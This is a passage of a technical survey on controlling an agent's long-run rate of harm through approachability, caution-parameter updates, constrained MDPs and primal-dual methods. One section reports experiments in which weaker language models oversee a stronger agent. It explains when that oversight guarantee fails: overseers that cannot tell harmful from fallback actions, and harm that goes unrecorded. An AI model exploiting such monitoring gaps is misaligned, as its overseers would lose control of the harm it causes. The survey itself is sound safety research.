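The benchmark itself is attainable if the environment can change the rewards but not the harm. In the example, it is also attainable if y never drops below 0.05, because r* is convex for y ≥ 0.05. The loss therefore comes from an environment that is sometimes safe enough that the limit does not bind and sometimes harmful enough that it does.

Later work has looked for guarantees between the hull and the benchmark, or for fairer benchmarks. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the agent only with policies that keep within the limit over every window of K rounds. In the half-and-half example with a short window, such a policy can play Risky at most half the time, because it would otherwise exceed the limit in the first half. Playing this fixed mix throughout earns 0.7, less than the agent's 0.85. Lowering the benchmark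 makes low regret possible again, but the same regret figure is then a weaker guarantee.

Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, keep the demanding benchmark and let the guarantee depend on how the environment behaves. They study adaptive conformal inference, which controls how often a predicted range misses the outcome, and add the length of the range as a second payoff coordinate. A miss corresponds to harm, and a short range to reward. The miss rate still converges to its target on any data. The length of the ranges depends on how restricted the data turn out to be, which the strategy does not need to know in advance. This is attractive to a designer because only the reward depends on the environment being benign.

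### Approachability and regret

Blackwell noticed in 1956 that his theorem yields algorithms with low regret. The payoff vector can have one coordinate for each fixed action, recording how much better that action would have done than the agent's own choice. If the agent drives the average of every coordinate to zero or below, its regret per round vanishes.

Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that a low-regret algorithm can solve any approachability problem. People had doubted this. In the example, let the payoff vector be g = (harm − 0.05, 0.43 − reward), so the target is the set of vectors with both coordinates at or below zero. The distance from an average payoff ḡ to this target is the largest value of ⟨u, ḡ⟩ over nonnegative vectors u of length at most 1. Each u puts one weight on excess harm and another on missing reward.

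A regret algorithm now sets the prices uₜ in each round, and the agent replies with a mix that makes ⟨uₜ, gₜ⟩ zero or negative whatever y is. It can always do so, by playing Risky when the price on harm is less than 0.6 times the price on missing reward, and Safe otherwise. The price-setter is trying to make Σ⟨uₜ, gₜ⟩ large. In hindsight its best fixed prices would have brought in T times the distance, and the prices it used brought in nothing or less. Its regret is therefore at least T times the distance, and so

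distance ≤ regret/T.

An algorithm that chooses the weights with low regret thus drives the average payoff towards the target. A target of another shape needs one more coordinate, which loosens the bound by a constant factor. Methods for constrained MDPs weight harm in the same way, using the multiplier λ.

The equivalence is useful in practice because each field can use the other's algorithms. When Mannor and colleagues proposed their strategy of calibrated forecasts in 2009, they knew of no computationally efficient way to produce such forecasts, so they used heuristics in their experiments. A year later, Abernethy and colleagues used their reduction to build the first efficient calibration algorithm. To reach a calibration error of ε, it needs time proportional to log(1/ε), while earlier methods needed time polynomial in 1/ε.

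An upper bound on regret carries over to approachability, but the best possible rate need not. In *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024) construct problems in which the agent can keep its average exactly in the target set, although no algorithm can bring regret to zero in the corresponding regret problem. A designer who knew only the regret bound would conclude that some excess harm was unavoidable when none was. Similarly, the constant 5% mix meets the target set {harm ≤ 0.05, reward ≥ 0.43} exactly in expectation from the first round, but the general 2L/√T bound does not show this.

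Dann and colleagues note that Blackwell's method with ordinary Euclidean distance gives regret of order √(TK) for a choice among K actions, while the optimum is of order √(T log K). For a thousand actions, the first rate is about twelve times the second. Measuring distance by the largest coordinate instead removes the gap.

### Gradient equilibrium

Gradient equilibrium is a more recent goal for learning algorithms. In each round, the algorithm sets a parameter θₜ and receives a vector gₜ that depends on it, typically the gradient of a loss. The algorithm must make the average of these vectors go to zero. If θ measures caution and gₜ = α − cₜ, the average goes to zero exactly when the long-run rate of harm equals α, so an algorithm for gradient equilibrium can directly control a rate of harm.

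Lee and colleagues proved that any algorithm for gradient equilibrium can be converted into one for approachability, and vice versa. An approachability algorithm achieves gradient equilibrium when −gₜ is the payoff vector and the target set is the single point 0. In the other direction, a gradient equilibrium algorithm supplies the directions u that Blackwell's algorithm would otherwise compute, and the agent responds to each one as before. Both conversions preserve the error rate up to constant factors. The result requires that the vectors never push θ further out once it is far from zero.

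As with regret, the equivalence is between algorithms, and an agent can reach one goal while missing the other. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 in every round and θ alternates between 1 and −1. The gradients are 1 and −1 and average to zero, so the sequence is in perfect equilibrium. But its loss is 1/2 higher per round than at θ = 0, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Similarly, an agent may hit its target rate of harm by swinging between too much caution and too little, and earn less reward because of the swings.

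Stronger regret guarantees can also carry over to gradient equilibrium. Lee and colleagues convert an algorithm with low regret over every time interval into one whose average gradient is small over every sufficiently long interval. Applied to harm, this guarantee would stop an agent from using a long safe period to offset a later burst of harm. However, the bound is loose at practical lengths. Ignoring constants, it is 0.047 for the 10,000 rounds ending at round 1,000,000, nearly as large as the limit of 0.05.

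Translating between regret and gradient equilibrium does not preserve the number of dimensions in general. With a single parameter, simple gradient descent reaches gradient equilibrium with an error of order 1/T, but no algorithm for one-dimensional regret can do better than order 1/√T per round. A general translation that kept the dimension the same would turn gradient descent into a regret algorithm that beats this lower bound. The known translation from regret adds a dimension.

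The equivalence also weakens when θ has a restricted range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium*, point out that it then guarantees only a modified goal, in which a correction term may cancel part of gₜ whenever θ is at the edge of its range. If caution is already at its maximum and the harm rate is still above α, the correction term cancels the excess, so the algorithm meets the modified goal even though its harm rate is too high.

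With a restricted range, the unmodified goal can be out of reach even when a fixed choice would have met it in hindsight. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a forecaster predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and wants its average prediction to match the average outcome, but may never predict more than 1/2. The sequence is either all zeros or half zeros followed by half ones, with equal probability. A constant prediction of 0 in the first case, or 1/2 in the second, would match the average exactly. But the forecaster cannot tell during the first half which sequence it faces. If it predicts low and ones follow, the limit of 1/2 prevents it from catching up, while if it predicts high and the zeros continue, its average ends up too high. Its expected error is at least 1/8, however long the sequence. Zhang and colleagues restore the guarantee in this example with a condition on short windows,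 much as Liakopoulos and colleagues did for the reward benchmark. If the average outcome in every window of H rounds is at most 1/2, the forecaster can predict the average of the previous H outcomes, and its error shrinks in proportion to H/T.

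## Adjusting a single caution parameter after each observed harm

Gradient descent on a single parameter can control an agent's rate of harm if the parameter is the agent's caution, λ. The agent raises λ after each harm and lowers it slightly after each harmless round:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(cₜ − α).

The step size η > 0 determines how strongly the agent adjusts its caution parameter λ after each observed harm. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* introduced this kind of update for predicted ranges. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, λ can be any parameter that makes an agent more careful, such as the weight a robot's planner gives to keeping away from people.

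Suppose the agent in the running example plays Risky while λ is below 1 and Safe otherwise, and starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.1. Each harm raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless round lowers it by 0.005, so one harm offsets 19 harmless rounds. Under Risky, λ rises by 0.015 per round on average, so the agent begins with roughly 70 rounds of Risky, which cause about 14 harms. It then alternates between playing Risky until a harm occurs, which takes five rounds on average, and playing Safe for about 15 rounds until λ is below 1 again. In the long run it plays Risky a quarter of the time, which is the best permitted share, without having to estimate the 0.2 probability of harm under Risky.

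### The telescoping proof

When the updates for T rounds are added up, all the intermediate values of λ cancel:

λ_{T+1} − λ₁ = η Σ (cₜ − α).

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

(1/T) Σ cₜ = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT).

This identity holds for any sequence of harms. If λ is bounded above, the excess over α shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

The ceiling comes from the fallback action. Suppose the agent causes no harm whenever λ is at or above some level λ_safe. From there λ can only fall. Any rise has to start below λ_safe, and one step adds at most η, so λ never exceeds λ_safe + η as long as it does not start above that level. The identity then becomes

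(1/T) Σ cₜ ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + 1]/T.

In the example, λ_safe = 1, λ₁ = 0 and η = 0.1, so the average excess is at most (10 + 1)/T = 11/T. This bound is 0.11 after 100 rounds and 0.011 after 1,000.

The bound is close to the best possible. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) construct a world in which the bold action always does harm. With the numbers above, λ would rise by 0.095 per round and pass 1 only after 11 harmful rounds. The total excess would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, just under the 11 that the bound allows.

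The proof does not use probability, so the bound on realised harm holds at every T even if the environment drifts, breaks down or reacts to the agent's caution. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 0.0011, much tighter than the general approachability bound of 0.028. But it does not guarantee any level of reward, and an agent that always plays Safe also satisfies it.

The guarantee for predicted ranges is two-sided, meaning the miss rate can stay neither above nor below α. It cannot stay below α because the method's least cautious setting predicts an empty range, which always misses. Only the upper bound is certain for an agent's rate of harm, because the agent's least cautious setting may happen to be harmless.

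### What the proof needs

The agent has to observe whether harm occurred in every round. If no harm were recorded, λ would fall by 0.005 per round and the agent would play Risky forever, at a true harm rate of 0.2. The identity would still hold, but only for recorded harm.

Enough caution must also reduce the harm, though not necessarily at once, since a robot may need several rounds to get out of somebody's way. *Conformal Decision Theory* therefore requires only that the agent be "eventually safe". This means that there is a level λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, if λ stays at or above λ_safe for K rounds in a row, the average harm over those rounds is at most α, whatever the environment does.

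The ceiling is then λ_safe + Kη. If λ passed it for the first time in some round, λ must have been at or above λ_safe throughout the previous K rounds, because it rises by at most η per round. Average harm over those rounds was then at most α, so λ cannot have risen over them and must already have been above the ceiling K rounds earlier, which is a contradiction. The total excess is now at most (λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K. In the example, K = 20 raises this bound from 11 to 30.

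Without this condition, the controller can fail. If Safe caused harm with probability 0.08, λ would rise by 0.003 per round on average, and the agent would end up playing Safe forever with a harm rate of 0.08. If the probability were 0.04, λ would tend to fall during Safe rounds, but a run of harms could still push it past any given ceiling, so the guarantee would hold only with high probability.

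A predictor can always meet this condition by giving a range that contains every possible outcome. An agent may have no action that always avoids harm. In the robot experiments of *Conformal Decision Theory*, one planner sometimes stopped because it could find no safe path, and pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Deferring to a human is a common fallback, but whether it is harmless depends on the application.

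### Noisy and late reports

The guarantee survives some imperfections in the harm signal. Overman and Bayati first let the controller see cₜ plus random noise that averages zero, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At any given T, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise adds at most

σ√(2 log(1/δ)/T)

to the average excess. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.039 after 1,000 rounds and 0.012 after 10,000. It soon exceeds the 11/T term, but it still shrinks to zero.

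The proof subtracts the accumulated noise from λ, which leaves a virtual parameter that follows the original update exactly. But the agent acts on the real λ. If the noise has understated the harm by a total of B so far, the virtual parameter may have to climb ηB higher before the agent becomes safe, which allows B more harms. Noise that averages zero accumulates only in proportion to √T, so its effect on the average vanishes as T grows. Biased noise can accumulate in proportion to T and may leave a permanent excess of up to the size of the noise. Harm that systematically goes unrecorded is therefore a more serious problem than inaccurate reports.

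Delayed reports weaken the guarantee less. If each report arrives at most D rounds late, the total excess grows by at most D, because the agent can cause at most D further harms before it learns of the first. A delay of up to 100 rounds raises the example's bound from 11/T to 111/T, or 0.011 after 10,000 rounds. This result holds only if every report eventually arrives.

### Choosing the step size

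A large η shortens the initial period of excess harm because λ reaches the safe level in fewer steps, but it makes the agent's caution fluctuate more. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* derives an error bound under which the best step size grows with the square root of how fast the ideal setting moves, so the best step size is larger when the environment changes faster.

That paper's experiments used a step of 0.005 and a target miss rate of 10%. The worst-case deviation is then 181/T, still 0.18 after 1,000 rounds. The results were much better than that. On daily stock data, the miss rate over moving two-year windows stayed within the range one would expect from independent coin tosses with a 10% chance of a miss. A method with a fixed setting drifted far from the target, for example on the shares of Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. (The stocks in the main comparison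 were picked from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.)

Overman and Bayati compared fixed and adjustable caution in a simulated grid where an agent walks to a goal and harms any animals in the cells it enters. The number of animals rises and falls with the seasons. Both agents had nearly the same harm rate, about 23%, but the agent with adjustable caution earned a reward of 70 and the one with fixed caution earned 62. The harm rate also varied less between runs with adjustable caution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

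### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Most of Overman and Bayati's work concerns language-model agents that weaker models oversee. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the main agent gives each candidate action a in situation s a utility U(s, a). Several overseers then score the same candidates, and one candidate is always the fallback action a₀. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's:

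Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), choosing the fallback in a tie, and then updates λ according to the harm. The overseers don't have to agree on what would be good. They only have to score harmful actions differently from the fallback. (Because of the absolute value, an action that they all prefer to the fallback also incurs a penalty.)

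The quality of the overseers determines λ_safe. Suppose a harmful action's utility is 0.5 higher than the fallback's. If the overseers' scores for the two differ by 0.5 in total, the system switches to the fallback at λ = 1. If they differ by only 0.05, it switches at λ = 10, and with η = 0.1 the permitted total excess rises from 11 to 101. Poor overseers prolong the initial excess but don't raise the long-run rate, provided they notice some difference. If they score the two actions identically, no value of λ makes the system prefer the fallback, and the guarantee fails.

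Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent, and five instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 were the overseers. Each setting had 10 runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and η = 0.1. A second experiment used 300 coding tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main agent. The table gives results for one of the games and for the coding tasks.

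| Target harm rate | Game: violations | Game: reward | Coding: harm rate | Coding: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | – | – | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| 20% | – | – | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | – | – | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No control | 21.5% | 54.0 | 55.0% | 29.0% |

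The harm rates were close to their targets. In one game, the 5% setting overshot by 1.2 percentage points, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. The loss in performance from control varied a lot. With a 15% target, the agent in this game earned as much as it did without control. In the other game, it earned 343 instead of 435. With a 5% target, the system solved 14.3% of the coding tasks, only slightly more than the fallback's 12.0%, while the uncontrolled agent solved 29.0%.

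The controller also handled sudden changes in danger. In another coding test, with a target harm rate of 5%, danger rose sharply after 100 tasks and fell again after 200. The controller's harm rates in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. A rival method that refitted its acceptance threshold to all past data had a harm rate of 18.2% in the middle phase.

The design of these experiments nearly guarantees that the controller's two premises hold. In the games, a Claude model labelled the violations, and only violations beyond those of the least harmful available option counted as harm. The fallback was that option, so its harm counted as zero even when every option was bad. In the coding tasks, the experimenters knew which patches were harmful and had arranged for the fallback to be harmless. Overman and Bayati note that in real use the labels may be sparse or come from a judge that makes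 mistakes.

### Bursts of harm after quiet periods

A longer harmless period allows a longer run of harm afterward. Suppose Risky is harmless for the first 1,000 rounds and harmful every time after that. By the end of the harmless period, λ has dropped to −5, and it then takes 64 harmful rounds in a row to raise it back above 1. The average harm is then 64/1,064, or 0.060, just within the bound. After 10,000 harmless rounds, the run of harm would last 537 rounds.

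A simple remedy is to stop λ from falling below zero, as Overman and Bayati did in their coding experiment. The identity then becomes an inequality, with average harm at most α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT), because the floor can only raise λ. In the example, λ stays between 0 and 1.1, so the total excess is at most 11 over any stretch of consecutive rounds, however long the quiet period before it. The burst shrinks to 11 rounds, but the agent gives up the unused part of its allowance. This may be one reason why the coding runs with targets of 20% and 25% ended at 17% and 21%.

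Even a short burst of harm can be unacceptable. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, a robot had to cross a busy area while staying, on average, at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest of four step sizes, its average distance was 3.3 metres, but it still collided with somebody. With the three larger steps, it had no collisions and arrived in 16 to 17 seconds. That was one scene, so it is weak evidence about the right step size in general. For extremely rare catastrophes, Overman and Bayati recommend separate monitoring of individual actions.

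### Caution unrelated to the risk at hand

The update changes λ in response to past harms, even though the next round may be no more dangerous than the last. In the running example, the agent plays Safe for about 15 rounds after each harm, although Risky is just as dangerous as before. The agent's decision rule can consider the current situation, as the overseers' scores do, but the guarantee does not require this, so a robot that looks around the corner before moving can have the same bound on harm as one that never looks.

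Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, measure the performance lost to such a guarantee when the environment is stable. They study predicted ranges for independent data from a single distribution. The ideal predictor for such data misses with probability exactly α in every round. A controller with a constant step never settles on the parameter value that achieves this, because every observation moves the parameter. In the running example, the expected harm per round likewise keeps jumping between 0.2 and 0, while the best stationary mix would hold it at 0.05.

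Some of this loss is unavoidable. With α = 0.05, the ideal predictor's count of misses over 10,000 rounds varies by chance with a standard deviation of 22, the same as the count of harms under the best stationary mix. An algorithm that must stay within 11 of the expected count therefore has to depart from the ideal predictor repeatedly. Gui and colleagues count the rounds in which only one of the two misses. If the miss rate must stay within a constant times T^−β of α on every sequence, the smallest achievable number of such rounds grows as T^max(1/2, β). At β = 1, the rate that the constant-step controller guarantees, this number grows in proportion to T. For β up to 1/2, it grows only as √T, which learning the distribution would require anyway.

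The algorithm that achieves these rates follows an ordinary prediction method until the running count of misses is about to leave its permitted band. It then predicts either a range that contains everything, which cannot miss, or an empty range, which always misses. This override depends only on the count. If the misses were harms, the agent would become cautious because it had used up its permitted number of harms, even if the current situation was safe.

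Designers who only want to limit harm have an easier task, because they can accept a rate below α. Gui and colleagues show that with a constant cap on excess misses and no lower limit, the unavoidable loss is again of order √T. A controller can therefore meet the tight 1/T guarantee on harm and still behave mostly sensibly in a stable world, although the constant-step controller does not do both.

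The conflict is sharper when the sequence of outcomes can be arbitrary. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares an algorithm's average range length with the length of the shortest fixed range that would have met the target in hindsight. Any algorithm guaranteed to stay within a given factor of that length must, on some sequences, exceed the target miss rate by a multiplicative factor. As with the reward benchmark in approachability, an algorithm that guarantees the average miss rate cannot also guarantee near-optimal performance.

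Other methods try to keep the risk within the limit in each round instead of correcting it afterwards. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a safe policy to choose how far a new policy may depart from it, so that the deployed policy's expected harm stays within the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a risk below the limit in each round with high probability. This would rule out long bursts of high risk in most runs, but the method assumes that the agent faces situations drawn independently from one distribution and knows a fallback policy whose risk is within the limit. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it gives no firm bound for any particular round.

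## Constrained Markov decision processes and penalty multipliers

A caution controller can limit harm even when actions have lasting effects, but its guarantee does not cover reward. To earn the most reward the harm limit allows, the agent has to consider how each action changes the situations it will face later. The standard model for this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP in which every action a in state s also has an expected harm c̄(s, a). The agent has to maximise its average reward while keeping its average harm at or below α.

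In a delayed version of the running example, the world has two states, Calm and Exposed. In Calm, Risky earns 1, Safe earns 0.4, and neither causes harm in that round. But Risky moves the agent to Exposed for the next round, where it earns 0.4 and causes harm with probability 0.2 whatever it does, before returning to Calm. An agent that judged each action only by the harm in the same round would consider Risky harmless and play it in every Calm round. Its average harm would be 0.1 per round, twice the limit.

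### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure q(s, a) of a policy is the long-run share of rounds in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares are nonnegative, add up to 1, and satisfy one balance equation for each state s′:

Σₐ q(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ q(s, a)·P(s′ | s, a).

The left side is the share of rounds the agent spends in s′, and the right side is the share of rounds that lead to s′. Any q that meets these conditions also yields a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a)/Σₐ′ q(s, a′).

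The conditions, the average reward Σ q(s, a)·r(s, a), and the average harm Σ q(s, a)·c̄(s, a) are all linear in q. If the designers know the CMDP, they can therefore find the best policy with a linear program. Linearity also makes the set of achievable reward and harm pairs convex. If two occupancy measures satisfy the conditions, so does any weighted average of them, and its reward and harm are the same weighted averages of theirs.

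In the delayed example, let x be the share of rounds in which the agent plays Risky in Calm. One Exposed round follows each of these, so the agent spends another share x in Exposed and plays Safe in Calm for the remaining 1 − 2x. Its average reward is x + 0.4x + 0.4(1 − 2x) = 0.4 + 0.6x, and its average harm is 0.2x. These formulas are the same as in the original example, so the best x is again 0.25, with a reward of 0.55. The agent spends three quarters of all rounds in Calm, so it plays Risky in one third of its Calm rounds.

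Averaging the action probabilities would not have worked, because it does not average the harm rates. An agent that never plays Risky has a harm rate of 0, and one that plays it in every Calm round has a rate of 0.1. Playing it in half of the Calm rounds makes x equal to 1/3, which gives a harm rate of 0.067 rather than the average of 0.05.

### Approachability with whole policies

Blackwell's theorem requires a game that stays the same whatever the agent does. A CMDP meets this requirement if the agent's run is split into episodes that each start fresh, with each episode treated as one round and each policy as one action. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use this idea to steer a vector of long-run measurements, such as harm and reward, into a convex target set. They allow mixed policies, which choose a policy at random before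 each episode. A mixed policy's expected measurements are a weighted average of those of the policies it mixes, so the achievable set is again convex.

Their algorithm follows the price-setting scheme of Abernethy and colleagues, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that does well at the current prices. After T rounds, the distance of the mixed policy from the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

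(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where B is the greatest length of a measurement vector, γ is the discount factor, ε₀ is how far each policy may fall short of the best one for its prices, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its measurements. With harm and reward as the two measurements, B is √2. Ignoring ε₀ and ε₁, the bound is then about 0.014 per step after 10,000 rounds. But each of these rounds may involve training a policy, and the errors ε₀ and ε₁ do not shrink as T grows. To save work, Miryoosefi and colleagues store earlier policies and reuse one whenever it is good enough for the new prices.

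The method was tested on a small grid in which a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. With the discounted probability of a crash limited to 0.2, the method met the limit after about 8,000 steps and reached a reward similar to that of an existing multiplier method. It could also limit how unevenly the rover visited the grid, which the existing method could not do.

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that any approachability algorithm of this kind yields a CMDP algorithm that needs only slightly more data. Most work on CMDPs, however, uses a more direct method, which leaves the reward as it is and penalizes only harm.

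### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Let r(π) and h(π) be the average reward and harm per step under policy π. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = r(π) − λ(h(π) − α).

For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of harm costs λ units of reward. Because the achievable set is convex, there is a price λ* at which the maximum of L equals r*, the best reward within the limit. (This property is called strong duality.) The primal-dual method searches for the policy and the price together. In each episode k it takes two steps:

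1. **Policy step.** The agent switches to a policy that maximises L(π, λₖ), or moves its current policy part of the way there. A common partial step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the reward minus λₖ times the harm that the agent expects from that action onwards, and then rescales the probabilities.
2. **Multiplier step.** The algorithm sets λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η(hₖ − α), where hₖ is the policy's expected harm, and clips the result to a range from 0 to Λ.

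The second step is the previous section's caution update, with expected harm in place of observed harm. The policy step differs from that section's in using λ as a penalty multiplier in planning, which gives a guarantee on reward too.

The cap Λ has to be larger than λ*, and the Slater condition makes it possible to choose one. Suppose some policy π₀ keeps harm below the limit by a margin ζ. At the price λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above r*, so r(π₀) + λ*ζ ≤ r*, and therefore

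λ* ≤ (r* − r(π₀))/ζ.

In the running example, π₀ is Always Safe and ζ is 0.05, so λ* is at most (0.55 − 0.40)/0.05 = 3. This bound is exact because each extra unit of permitted harm allows three more units of reward. Designers who knew only the margin ζ and that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would have to use the bound 1/ζ = 20.

### The guarantee for the average

The proof is short if the agent knows the CMDP and always plays a best response. Write gₖ = hₖ − α for the excess in episode k, rₖ for the average reward per step, R = Σ (r* − rₖ) for the regret and V = Σ gₖ for the signed violation. The best permitted policy was available in episode k, and its Lagrangian is at least r*. The agent's choice did at least as well, so

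r* − rₖ ≤ −λₖgₖ.

For the multiplier, compare λₖ with any fixed λ between 0 and Λ. Clipping never moves λₖ₊₁ further from λ, so

(λₖ₊₁ − λ)² ≤ (λₖ − λ)² + 2η(λₖ − λ)gₖ + η²gₖ².

Summing over K episodes cancels the intermediate squares. With λ₁ = 0 and every gₖ between −1 and 1, this leaves

Σ (λ − λₖ)gₖ ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηK/2.

Adding the policy inequality removes the terms with λₖ:

R + λV ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηK/2.

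Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret by ηK/2. Setting λ = Λ gives a bound that includes the violation, but a large negative regret could still hide a large violation. Strong duality rules this out. No policy can beat r* by more than λ* times its excess harm, so R ≥ −λ*V, and therefore

(Λ − λ*)V ≤ Λ²/(2η) + ηK/2.

With Λ = 2λ* and η = Λ/√K, the violation is at most 2√K and the regret at most λ*√K. In the example, after 10,000 episodes, the average harm exceeds the limit by at most 0.02 and the average reward falls short by at most 0.03.

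An agent that does not know the CMDP uses optimistic estimates. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and subtracts one from its estimated harm, both proportional to 1/√n after n tries. The resulting errors add up to order √K over the run, so regret and signed violation keep the same rate with larger constants. Because the agent underestimates harm at first, it tries some actions that turn out to be dangerous.

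### Why only the average meets the limit

With a penalty multiplier of 3, Risky has a penalized value of 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as Safe. The best response is Always Risky when the multiplier is below 3 and Always Safe when it is above 3. The desired policy, which chooses Risky 25% of the time, is a best response only when the multiplier is exactly 3, and every other mix is equally good there.

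Suppose the agent breaks ties in favour of Safe, and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1. Each episode of Always Risky raises λ by 0.015, so the agent plays 200 of them before λ reaches 3. It then cycles through one episode of Always Risky and three of Always Safe. Over 10,000 episodes it plays Always Risky 2,650 times. The signed violation is 2,650 × 0.15 − 7,350 × 0.05 = 30, all from the first 200 episodes, and it grows no further. But the cancellation-free violation is 2,650 × 0.15 = 397.5, and every cycle adds another 0.15.

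The regret in this run is −90, which is −3 times the signed violation, so the bound R ≥ −λ*V holds with equality.

Changing the step size does not stop the flipping. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, a larger step size made a standard primal-dual algorithm oscillate faster, but the oscillations stayed the same size.

### Removing the oscillation

Efroni and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a Lagrangian method could have sublinear regret and violation without cancellation across episodes. Algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode already had bounds of order √K for both, because they compute the right mixture directly. But solving linear programs takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and most practical methods for large problems are primal-dual.

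Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer with the augmented Lagrangian, which makes the penalty quadratic. The agent maximises

r(π) − [λ + η(h(π) − α)]₊²/(2η).

The marginal penalty for harm is now λ + η(h(π) − α), which increases with the policy's harm h(π). At λ = 3 in the running example, this penalty equals 3 exactly when h(π) = α, so the 25% mix is the only best response. The algorithm achieves cancellation-free bounds of order √K on both regret and violation.

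However, the agent must know a policy that is strictly within the limit, know the policy's margin, and start by playing it for many episodes. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the number of episodes is N·S·A·H⁴ divided by the square of the policy's margin over an episode, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of possible next states and H the number of steps per episode. With S = 10, A = 2, N = 2, H = 10 and a margin of 0.05 per step, the agent earns the safe policy's reward for 1.6 million episodes.

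The first primal-dual method with a cancellation-free guarantee came from Müller and colleagues in 2024. It requires a strictly safe policy to exist, but the agent need not know it. The method adds a regularisation term to the Lagrangian:

τ(entropy of π + λ²/2).

Entropy is largest when the policy is most random, so the entropy term favours policies that mix actions, and the λ² term keeps the multiplier λ from oscillating. Together they give the problem a unique solution, and the policies converge to it instead of circling it.

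The unique solution is slightly wrong, though. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives h(π) − α = τλ, so the regularised policy exceeds the limit whenever λ is positive. With τ = 0.01, the agent in the example plays Risky about 40% of the time, for a harm rate of 0.08. Longer runs therefore need a smaller τ, but this also slows convergence to the solution. This trade-off leads to the slow K^0.93 rate for both regret and violation. The theoretical setting is τ = K^(−1/7), which is still 0.14 for a million episodes, and at that value the regularised solution of the example plays Risky 95% of the time. Müller and colleagues chose their simulation settings empirically because the theoretical ones need very many episodes to show any benefit.

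### Zero violation through a tighter limit

If a method exceeds its limit by a known amount, its designers can compensate by giving the algorithm a limit of α − m instead of α. Over K episodes, the margin m offsets Km of the excess. With the bound V ≤ 2√K from above, m = 2/√K reduces the guaranteed signed violation to zero.

For 10,000 episodes of the example, the margin is 0.02, so the agent aims for a harm rate of 0.03. Lowering the harm rate reduces the best average reward by three times as much, from 0.55 to 0.49, which is a loss of 600 over the run. This loss grows only as √K, so the regret stays at the usual rate. But "zero violation" here refers to the sum at the end of the run. The agent still alternates between its two policies, now using Always Risky in 15% of episodes, and its cancellation-free violation is at least 225.

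If the algorithm already has a cancellation-free bound, a margin m can keep most individual episodes within the true limit α. Suppose the cancellation-free violation of the tighter limit is at most √K. By the earlier counting argument, at most √K/m episodes can exceed α. With m = K^(−1/4) and a million episodes, the margin is about 0.032 and at most about 32,000 episodes can exceed α.

FlexDOME, an early 2026 algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, combines a margin with regularisation. A cancellation-free bound requires the margin to be at least as large as the estimation error in almost every episode. Both the regularisation and the margin shrink as t^(−1/6) with the episode number t. The estimation error shrinks at least as fast, up to logarithmic factors, so a large enough constant in the margin covers it. The cancellation-free violation then grows with T only through logarithmic factors. However,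 the margins lower the reward. They add up to order T^(5/6), and the regret is of the same order.

These rates are hard to reach in practice. In the running example, Safe is only 0.05 below the limit. Even with a constant of 1, the margin t^(−1/6) exceeds 0.05 until episode 20⁶, or 64 million, and no policy satisfies the tightened limit before then. The proof allows the largest possible violation in these early episodes, which makes the "constant" enormous. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001. With that change, FlexDOME kept violations near zero on random problems with 20 states and earned slightly less reward than a competing algorithm when the limit was fixed, but those runs don't test the margin that the theorem requires.

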